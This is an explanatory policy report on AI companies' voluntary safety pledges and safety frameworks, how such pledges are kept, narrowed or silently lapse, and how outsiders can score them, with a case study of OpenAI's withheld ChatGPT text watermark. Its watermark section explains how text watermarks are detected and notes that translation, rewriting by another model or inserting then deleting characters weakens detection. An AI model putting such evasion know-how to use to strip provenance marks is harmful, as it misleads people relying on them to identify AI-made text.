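# How a pledged safety measure loses priority inside a company

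## What AI companies promised, and what can become of a promise

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to let outsiders test their models, mark AI-made images and audio, pay people who report flaws, and stop work on any model they cannot make safe. This report calls such a promise a *pledge*, meaning a company's public statement that it will take or keep up a stated measure that no law requires at the time. Companies have kept some of these pledges. They have acted late on others, scaled them back or stopped mentioning them, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company had a good reason or simply cared more about something else.

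### Washington, Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

On 21 July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

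1. attack their own models, with staff and with outside experts, to find dangerous behaviour (the trade calls this red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way of telling when sound or pictures come from AI;
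6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they suit;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple followed in July 2024. The eight headings stayed the same between the rounds, but the scope changed. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered only models more powerful than the company's own best.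 The change was probably sensible, since a firm like Salesforce might never have built anything the July wording covered, but it means that anyone checking a pledge has to know which text the company signed.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the commitments' lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

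On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next round of promises, an international one called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including all seven companies from July 2023 and Cohere and IBM from the September group. The seven newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later.

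These companies promised more than the White House signatories had. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), kept in the document archive AGORA, committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable. In the extreme, the company would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks below them. The signatories also repeated the White House list almost item by item, so xAI and Samsung took on the reward and marking pledges without having signed anything in Washington. They also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach and the reasons for it, and so accepted a standard by which outsiders can judge later changes.

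A *safety framework* is a company's published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve such documents. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve date from 2025.

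Companies rewrite these frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers in California to publish a framework and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the fine at up to $1 million per violation, but notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies still decide most of what goes into their frameworks, so a promise to pause that a company adds voluntarily is a pledge when made, even if breaking it later could lead to a fine.

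### Four measures in plain words

*Provenance marking* means attaching information to content that shows AI made or edited it. This can be a *watermark*, a signal in the content itself that software can detect, or *Content Credentials*, signed metadata that is attached to a file under an open industry standard called C2PA and records how the file was made. Someone who receives an alarming photo of a flooded street in a family chat could run it through a checker and learn that it came from an image generator.

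*Staged release* means giving access to a model in steps, to few users or with limited functions first, so that problems show before wide release. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos system in 2026. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and Anthropic did not release a safeguarded successor to the public until June. None of the eight White House commitments covers staged release, so anyone who wants to hold a company to it needs to cite another document.

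A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws under published rules. For example, a customer might notice that changing one digit in a web shop's address bar opens a stranger's order, report it to the shop, and receive a few hundred dollars. With an AI model, the flaw may be a prompt that gets the model to break its safety rules, and not every company's programme pays for reports of that kind.

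A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. It is like a fairground owner's promise to keep a ride shut until its safety bars pass inspection. The promise is easy to keep until the bars fail on a busy day. Four leading developers have since weakened or voided their pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Seven things that can happen to a pledge

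Imagine a company, Brightwater, which announces in January that from 30 June every picture its image generator makes will carry a watermark.

| Outcome | Meaning | What Brightwater does |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company does what it promised and keeps doing it. | It marks every picture from 30 June, and still does two years later. |
| Late | The measure arrives after the date. | It starts in November. |
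| Narrowed | The pledge stays formally in force, but the company reads or rewrites it to cover less. | It marks pictures from its free app only, and explains that "every picture" always meant the app. |
| Made conditional | The pledge binds only if something else holds. | In May it adds that it will start once its two largest rivals do. |
| Withdrawn | The company openly says it no longer holds to the pledge. | It publishes a post saying that no watermark is coming. |
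| Silently lapsed | The measure ends without any announcement. | It marks pictures for a year. The next generator comes out without a watermark, and the help page disappears. |
| Replaced | Another measure takes its place. | It drops the watermark and attaches signed metadata to each file. |

Real pledges do not always fit one row. A company that misses a deadline and never mentions it again can stay "late" indefinitely. In December 2025, some ten months after the summit in France, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework from four of the original sixteen Seoul signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one. Unless the companies say, outsiders cannot tell whether those pledges are late or have lapsed. IBM instead summarised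 its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Whether either counts as a replacement depends on how strictly one reads the Seoul wording about a framework "focused on severe risks".

A company can also be credited with keeping a promise when it has done only a weak version of what it pledged. In 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies had technically met most of their White House commitments, but often weakly, because the wording was so vague that weak measures arguably complied.

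### Losing priority, or changing course for a good reason

A measure *loses priority* when the people who run a company give it less time, money or reach because something else, such as a launch date, comes first. None of the outcomes in the table proves that this has happened. Brightwater's engineers may have found that saving a picture at a smaller size removes the watermark, so the measure never did much. They may have found a better measure, or a law may have replaced the pledge. The White House signatories allowed for this last case by intending to keep their commitments only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

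Three questions help separate a justified revision of a pledge from a loss of priority. Did the company announce the change? Could an outsider check the reason for it? Did the company then adopt an equivalent safeguard?

It is often hard to establish whether a company announced a change, because the company may mention a commitment without explaining how it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks commitment by commitment, then checked the changes against what each company had told readers. The eight revisions that came with some account of the changes contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent, meaning that a reader of the account alone would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases the account named the commitment or its general type, so on a lenient count the silent share falls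 to 30%. Weakenings were silent more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%). Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example of a doubled pace ("e.g. 2x") from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels.

These figures need some care because language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The coders also disagreed about the line between "announced" and "partly announced", though weakenings still outnumbered strengthenings when other models did the coding. Zhu does not treat silence in a changelog as proof of motive either, since the people who write it may be more eager to mention what they have added.

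A company's reason for changing a commitment is checkable if an outsider could find out that it is false. Anyone can shrink one of Brightwater's pictures and see whether the watermark survives, but there is no way to test a claim like "our approach has matured". A reason given for a whole revision can also fail to explain why each commitment was weakened or removed. California's law requires a company to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change, but Zhu points out that the company need not list what it changed. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had grown weaker between versions without clear justification, and they conclude that outsiders without change logs or reasons cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. If the stated reason is a new law, outsiders can read the law to see whether it affects the promise. For example, a statute about publishing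 safety frameworks does not release a company from a promise to watermark pictures.

A replacement safeguard is equivalent if it does the same job for the same products and there is no long gap between the old safeguard and the new one. Brightwater's metadata may fail this test, because a screenshot drops the metadata but might well have kept the watermark. Sometimes a safeguard that seems to be gone has only moved. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found nothing in the company's account of the revision that directed readers there. Someone who read only that account would have thought the commitments had been dropped.

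The answers can't simply be added up into a score. A company can honestly announce that it is dropping a measure and give the true, checkable reason that its rivals were pulling ahead, but if it puts nothing in the measure's place, the measure has still lost priority. Removing a watermark that never worked, however, does little harm even if nothing replaces it. The fair comparison is with the protection people actually had before the change, so the question about an equivalent safeguard usually deserves the most weight.

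### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can read and save what a company publishes and test its products, but they mostly cannot see the meeting where the launch date took priority over a safety measure, the number of engineers on the watermark team, or the test result that somebody chose not to publish. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claim thorough red-teaming, outsiders know neither the results nor exactly what the testers were looking for.

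A company may keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on their public documents, and they stress that the companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on securing model weights, but some of them may protect the weights well and say nothing publicly for security reasons.

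Company documents are the best evidence of what a company promised. OpenAI published the White House list on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*, including the scope clause, so there is little doubt about what it accepted. Documents are much weaker evidence of why something changed, because their writers choose what to explain, and a written policy may not match what staff do. Documents can also change without a new version number, so a dated copy is better evidence than a link. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes.

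Leaked internal messages and memos can reveal more about how a decision was made, since people wrote them at the time and for colleagues. The Future of Life Institute notes that in July 2025 leaked xAI documents revealed that the company had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations for a project to train its chatbot. Outsiders might otherwise never have heard of the project. But whoever leaks a document chooses which pages to pass on, and the leak may not include the reply that settled the matter.

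Former employees, and current employees who speak without permission, can supply details that company documents leave out, such as who objected and what answer they got. The public learned from such people that testing was hurried before OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o. These witnesses may have seen only part of what happened in the company, and some have a grievance. Their accounts are strongest when other evidence supports them. For example, a former Brightwater engineer who describes how the company stopped watermarking its pictures is much easier to believe if anyone can generate a picture and find no watermark in it.

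Some former staff are not free to criticize the companies they worked for. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute found no public whistleblower policy and no public record of whistleblower cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The lack of cases may mean that staff there have nothing to report or that they have no safe way to report problems.

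## Turning a pledge into something that can be checked

In one of the White House commitments, companies promise to work on "protecting children". Nobody can check whether they have kept that promise, because the text doesn't specify what would count. None of the eight commitments came with a standard for satisfactory conduct, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own tests before they could score any company. An outsider who wants to judge a single pledge has to do the same. It is best to write the test before looking at what the company did, because it's easy to choose a test that gives the expected answer.

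### The procedure

The work goes in this order:

1. Save the text of the pledge, with its date.
2. Split it into separate duties.
3. For each duty, write down the action, the products it covers, the deadline, the conditions, the person responsible and the evidence that would show delivery.
4. Compare each later version with the saved text, word by word.

A link is not enough for the first step, because pages can change or disappear. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep, and the White House's copies are now on an archive site. A dated PDF, plus a copy in a public web archive, lets other people confirm what the page contained that day.

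Splitting a pledge into separate items matters because one sentence often holds several promises, and a company can keep one and forget the rest. Options joined by "or" need particular care. The commitment on outside reports of flaws lets a company either set up a new bounty or add its AI systems to a bounty it already runs. Wang and colleagues scored these options as separate items, so Adobe, which had added its image generator to its existing bounty, got one point out of two, although either option was enough to meet the commitment.

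### One sentence, worked through

The third White House commitment is about model weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. One sentence of the commitment contains two duties. The company promises "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", and it promises a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights. The record for the duty to limit access looks like this:

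| What to write down | What the text gives |
|---|---|
| Action | Give access to the weights only to staff who need them for their job. |
| Products covered | Unreleased weights "for models in scope". |
| Deadline | No date. The July 2023 companies made the commitments "immediately". |
| Conditions | The commitment lasts until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. |
| Person responsible | Nobody. |
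| Evidence of delivery | Nothing specified. An assessor might accept a published access policy that mentions the weights, or an auditor's statement of how many people can reach them. |

The duty to detect insider threats has the same gaps, and it describes the required action more vaguely. The detection programme has to match the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. That is a real standard, but only someone who knows how the company protects those secrets can apply it.

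The gaps in the table are also worth recording. If a pledge has no date, the company can always say it is still working on the measure, and outsiders don't know whom to ask if the pledge names no one. Most safety frameworks, though much longer, also name no one responsible. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Microsoft's explicitly made particular executives owners of risks, and eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

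### How the scope clause decides the result

The words "in scope" refer to a sentence at the top of the document that defines which models count. The paragraph on weights is identical in the two White House texts, but it applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" in July 2023, and to models more powerful than the signatory's own best in September.

Suppose Brightwater also makes a language model. A year after signing, it trains a better one that is still behind GPT-4, and leaves the weights on a server that all 300 employees can open. This doesn't break its pledge if it signed the July text, because the new model is below the industry frontier, but it does if it signed the September text, because the new model beats Brightwater's previous best.

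The September clause usually covers more, since a model that beats the whole industry normally beats its maker's earlier models too. But it may cover less in one case, because it refers to the best model the company has "produced", while the July clause illustrates the frontier with *released* models. A company with a stronger unreleased model could release one that beats everything on the market and still argue that the September clause doesn't cover it. Both clauses also leave out the smaller, cheaper models that companies sell alongside their best one. Neither clause affects duties that don't mention models, such as research on societal risks.

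The meaning of "current" also becomes unclear after a few years. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the July clause to cover only the next generation of models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the clause excluded any system only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently narrow-purpose systems as well. Nearly every flagship model of 2026 is in scope if the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, but only a model that leads the whole industry is in scope if the frontier moves with the market. Under the second reading, the clause never applies to a company that always comes second. Fixing the frontier at July 2023 seems more sensible because the text names the models it refers to, but assessors should record which reading they used.

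Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, whichever text the company had signed. This treats all the companies alike, but a July signatory whose flagship was weaker than GPT-4 could lose points over duties that the text it signed didn't yet impose.

### Comparing versions word by word

The September text also has to be compared with the July text word by word, because the eight headings don't show how the promise on red-teaming changed. Both texts include red-teaming and name the same dangers, among them help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The July companies promised to give these dangers "significant attention". The September companies promised the same "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and each company can decide what is relevant.

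Changing one word can matter a lot. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found that the later version replaced "would" with "may" throughout. In February xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it might give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" also became "may notify".

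Any word processor can mark such differences, but it will also mark hundreds of trivial ones. A change matters if it alters one of the six rows of the table: the action, the products, the deadline, the conditions, the person or the evidence. Replacing "would" with "may" alters the action, because the company no longer promises anything in particular. But a weaker text doesn't prove weaker protection, since, as Stelling and colleagues note, a company could simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice.

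### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on all 16 White House signatories. They turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, two to seven for each commitment, and scored every company on every item, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

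Two researchers scored every item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement rate was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which seems fair.

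Wang and colleagues published the conference version of their paper on 15 October 2025. The average company score is 53.3% in its results section, 54% in its abstract, and 52% in the abstract of a longer preprint. One percentage point is about five of the 480 scores, so the choice of version hardly changes the overall picture. It can matter more for a single company, such as Microsoft, which scored 83.3% according to the preprint's text but 73% in the preprint's score table and the conference version.

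OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 items), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3% (four items). Apple had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July companies' business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, took the top six places.

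Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, whether the average is the 17% in the abstract or the 22.9% in the results section of the same version. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the text lists among the eleven companies with no points, although the score table in the preprint gives it all three.

### What a zero can mean, and what a one can hide

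A 0 meant that the researchers hadn't found enough public evidence, either because they found no document or because the one they found wasn't specific enough. Anthropic got a 0 for limiting access to its weights because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically saying that the company restricted access to the weights. Even so, it seems unlikely that anyone at Anthropic could simply copy them.

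Some companies may keep quiet for security reasons, but Wang and colleagues think that others could probably publish something without weakening their security, because at least one company met each of the three items on weights. They also concede that the duty made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models. A score of 0 can therefore mean that a company neglects its weights, protects them without saying so publicly, or has hardly any to protect.

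Someone judging a single pledge can avoid this confusion by allowing three answers for each duty: the company has shown that it delivered, there is no evidence either way, or there is evidence that it did not deliver. Testimony from a former employee that every intern could download the weights would be much worse than a company publishing nothing, but a yes-or-no scheme scores both as 0.

A score of 1 can also mislead. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the child-protection point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, although its end-to-end encryption hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. Companies without audio or image models also got full marks for marking such content by default. Without those four points, Anthropic's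 score would fall from 80% to 77%.

The total also depends on how the White House phrased its list. Public reporting counts more than twice as much as protecting model weights, because the text names seven things to report and protecting the weights has only three items. Nothing suggests that the drafters thought reporting was more than twice as important. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average in the preprint's table drops to 49%.

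### Scoring the safety frameworks

Yes-or-no items suit a list of short promises but work less well for a safety framework, which may run to dozens of pages and bind the company firmly on some points and barely on others. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, using a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. The criteria are drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. Some criteria carry more weight than others, and a phrase like "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

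Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores look bad partly because the standard is so demanding, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices.

Their more telling number is the score a company would get if it adopted the practices that scored best among the twelve companies on each criterion, which doesn't require matching the nuclear industry. The abstract gives this score as 51%, almost three times the median, but the results section gives 54%. The difference comes from risk analysis, which is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. OpenAI scored 28% on risk analysis, the highest of any single company, so somebody may have copied that number into the summary by mistake, and 54% is probably right.

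The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75%. Governance here means things like risk committees and internal audits, which banks have had for a long time. A company can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks, but it is harder to argue that nobody knows how to set up an audit department.

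A company may find it easy to write an ambitious document if it expects never to have to act on it. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write G42's framework.

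The scores also measure only what companies have written down. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also don't show whether a measure is any good. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold clearly, even if it sets the threshold so high that no model reaches it.

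### Choices for an assessor

Anyone doing such an assessment has to decide what evidence to accept. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had published themselves, so any reader can check the result, but each company controlled its own score. This method favors companies that disclose more and misses failures they don't mention. Stelling and colleagues accepted even less, reading only the frameworks, and scored Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that accepts a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. The rankings differ because a company can have a firmly worded framework without a good record of publishing research, and vice versa.

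Another way to check a pledge is to ask the company about it. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon asking for a statement on its progress with the White House commitments and gave it about four weeks to reply. Earlier that year the magazine MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories similar questions, and all but Inflection answered, according to Wang and colleagues. A reply can reveal unpublished work, but it is still the company's own account. Meta, for example, has claimed to meet the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

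Leaks are a third source, but some companies require departing employees to stay silent, so an absence of leaks shouldn't count in a company's favour. It is probably best to score the public evidence first and record leaks and replies separately, so readers can see which conclusions depend on them.

The choice between yes-or-no and graded scores depends mostly on how much is being scored. For a single duty, a yes or no with a sentence of explanation is usually enough. For a whole framework, grades can show that a promise was partly kept, but assessors will argue about where the lines fall. Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. Letter grades imply less precision than percentages. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria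 concrete.

Scoring a company on a single date can't show a measure losing priority. A company that earned a 1 in December 2024 might have dropped the measure the following spring. To detect that, an assessor has to score the company again using the same criteria and the same kinds of evidence. SaferAI's 2024 assessment drew on all public documents and the later one only on frameworks, so a company's score could have fallen between them without any change in its promises. Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

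## Marking AI-made content: the text watermark held back and the image labels that get lost

OpenAI had a working way to mark ChatGPT's text by about 2023, but it offered users no text watermark until October 2026, after EU law had begun to require one. In the meantime, it labelled its pictures with metadata that doesn't survive a screenshot. OpenAI had pledged to mark pictures and sound but not text, so holding back the text tool didn't break the pledge, though it may look like the worse failure.

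### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is quite likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and readers hardly care which. A text watermark uses many of these unimportant choices to leave a pattern.

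Normally a random number settles each choice. In a watermarked model the software combines a secret key with the last few words and computes numbers that look random, but that anyone with the key can compute again later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022, during a two-year safety project at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. The key gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1.
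2. The software works out r^(1/p) for each candidate, where p is the model's probability for that token.
3. It writes the token with the highest result.

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.41, so the software writes "grey". The key gives different r values after different words, and over many sentences the software still chooses "overcast" 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark. But whichever word it chooses will tend to have a high r.

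The detector looks for those high numbers. It needs the text and the key, though not the model or the user's prompt. For each token it computes r again, and then it adds up a score:

S = −ln(1 − r₁) − ln(1 − r₂) − … − ln(1 − rₙ)

The "grey" above adds −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. In human-written text, the r values are random, and each token adds 1 on average. The score of an unmarked text therefore follows a known curve, the gamma distribution, and *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) describes the test as a comparison with that curve. In watermarked text, a choice between two equally likely words adds 1.5 on average, because the software always takes the word with the larger r. If only one word is possible, the average stays at 1 and the word gives no evidence of a watermark.

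To see why length matters, imagine a text in which one token in four is a choice between two equally likely words and the other three are forced. Watermarked tokens then add 1.125 on average. If the threshold is high enough that only 1% of unmarked texts pass it, the sums come out like this:

| Tokens | Average score, unmarked | Threshold | Average score, watermarked | Watermarked texts detected |
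|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 112.5 | about 12% |
| 400 | 400 | 448 | 450 | just over half |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,695 | 1,800 | over 99% |

Quadrupling the length of a text quadruples the watermark's surplus but only doubles the random variation in the score. A detector may therefore miss the watermark in a paragraph even when it clearly finds it in an essay in the same style.

Another family of schemes changes the model's token probabilities. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the key splits the vocabulary at each step into a green list and a red list, and the software makes green tokens a little likelier. The detector then counts green tokens. Changing the probabilities reduces quality somewhat. Aaronson's scheme doesn't change the probabilities of any single answer, but with a fixed key, repeated answers to the same question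 become more alike. Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament between them, using the key to decide which ones advance. This method can work with or without changing the probabilities.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models. On prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different set of random numbers would have. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had no measurable effect on the other's, and detection was close to chance. Code has to be exact, which leaves few word choices that the watermark's key can influence.

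### OpenAI's text tool, 2022 to 2024

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early tool comes from an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents and people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) summarises that report. According to the summary, Aaronson said at the end of 2022 that OpenAI planned to present the work in more detail within months, but it didn't. By about the summer of 2023 the tool was ready, and releasing it would have been "just a matter of pressing a button".

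According to the documents, the tool was 99.9% effective when given enough text from ChatGPT. That figure means little without the text length and the false-alarm rate. In the example above, the same detector finds an eighth of the short texts and nearly all of the long ones.

*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), quotes the Journal's passage on two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In the first, which the company commissioned, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and just under 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not.

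The Decoder and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* both report that nearly a third of users would be put off, and leave out the condition about a rival. That condition matters because the survey suggests that OpenAI might lose users by going first, but doesn't show what they would do if every company marked its text. The two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can want to know whether other people's texts come from a machine and still not want a mark in their own.

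Staff discussed giving the detector directly to educators, or to companies that help schools find plagiarism. In early June 2024, OpenAI decided to look at less controversial alternatives instead. It wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one its "credibility as responsible actors" would be at risk. OpenAI explained the tool publicly only after a leak led to the Journal's report, when it added an account of the tool to an older blog post. The tool had been ready for about a year by then.

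### How good were the reasons?

OpenAI's first reason was that people could remove the watermark, which it called "trivial" to get around. By OpenAI's account, the detector worked well on paraphrased text but less well when someone translated the text, had another model rewrite it, or inserted a special character between words and then deleted it.

Editing does weaken the watermark, because changing a word spoils the score for that word and for the next few, since the key's numbers depend on the words before. Suppose the numbers depend on the three preceding tokens and an editor replaces a quarter of all tokens at random. A token then keeps its signal only if it and all three predecessors survive, which happens about 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). The detector would need roughly ten times as much text to be equally sure. Detection of OpenAI's later watermark also falls, to 17%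 after a quarter of the words change, according to the headline of Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

A text watermark that determined cheats can remove may still catch people who paste in an answer without editing it. OpenAI accepted the same weakness in the metadata it began adding to its pictures in 2024, which anyone can remove by taking a screenshot. It said it was concentrating on pictures and sound because they carried higher risks. That is a fair reason for labelling pictures first, but a weaker one for leaving a finished text tool unused.

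A better version of the objection is that cheats can switch to another model. Willison argued that with several capable models on the market, watermarking one of them was ineffective and put its maker at a competitive disadvantage. Even a law can't fully solve this, because people who download a model and run it themselves control how it picks its words, as InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* points out.

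OpenAI's second reason was that the watermark could harm people who write English as a foreign language and use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Their text would carry the mark even if the ideas were their own, and a teacher might treat it as cheating. This differs from the problem with software that guesses from style, which may misclassify prose these people wrote themselves as machine-written. A watermark detector checks only for the key's pattern, so it has no particular tendency to make that error.

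How much harm this does depends on what people ask the model to do. Anthropic says that when its model Claude only corrects grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected, but that a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout. So the detector couldn't distinguish a student who wrote an essay in Korean and had it translated from one who wrote nothing. That seems a serious problem for schools. Nobody knows how large it is because, according to Nemecek and colleagues, no company with a text watermark has published results by language or user group. A trial with some of the educators OpenAI had in mind could have provided some evidence.

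OpenAI also warned that even a low rate of false alarms adds up over large volumes of text. At a rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse 100 students. But whoever runs the detector can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. In the example above, a threshold that flags only one in a million unmarked texts still catches about half of the watermarked texts of 1,600 tokens. The detector would be almost useless on a single paragraph at that threshold, which is a good reason to use it only on longer texts.

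Together, these reasons justify caution about who gets the detector and what a positive result proves. They are a weaker justification for a three-year delay, and the fear of losing users to rivals without a watermark was probably at least as important.

### Why this didn't break the White House pledge

In January 2025, Google answered questions from the Brennan Center and quoted the relevant White House commitment, which is to help users understand "if audio or visual content is AI-generated". Its answer is in a collection of emails that opens with one from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025), *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th*. The commitment doesn't mention text, so OpenAI could withhold its text watermarking tool indefinitely without breaking this promise.

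Aaronson, a researcher, said in 2022 that the company planned to present some work, which is much less than the company promising to put it in a product. The text watermark plainly lost priority, but it fits none of the outcomes for a pledge because the company never made one. An assessor who looks only at broken promises will miss cases like this.

### The EU makes marking a duty

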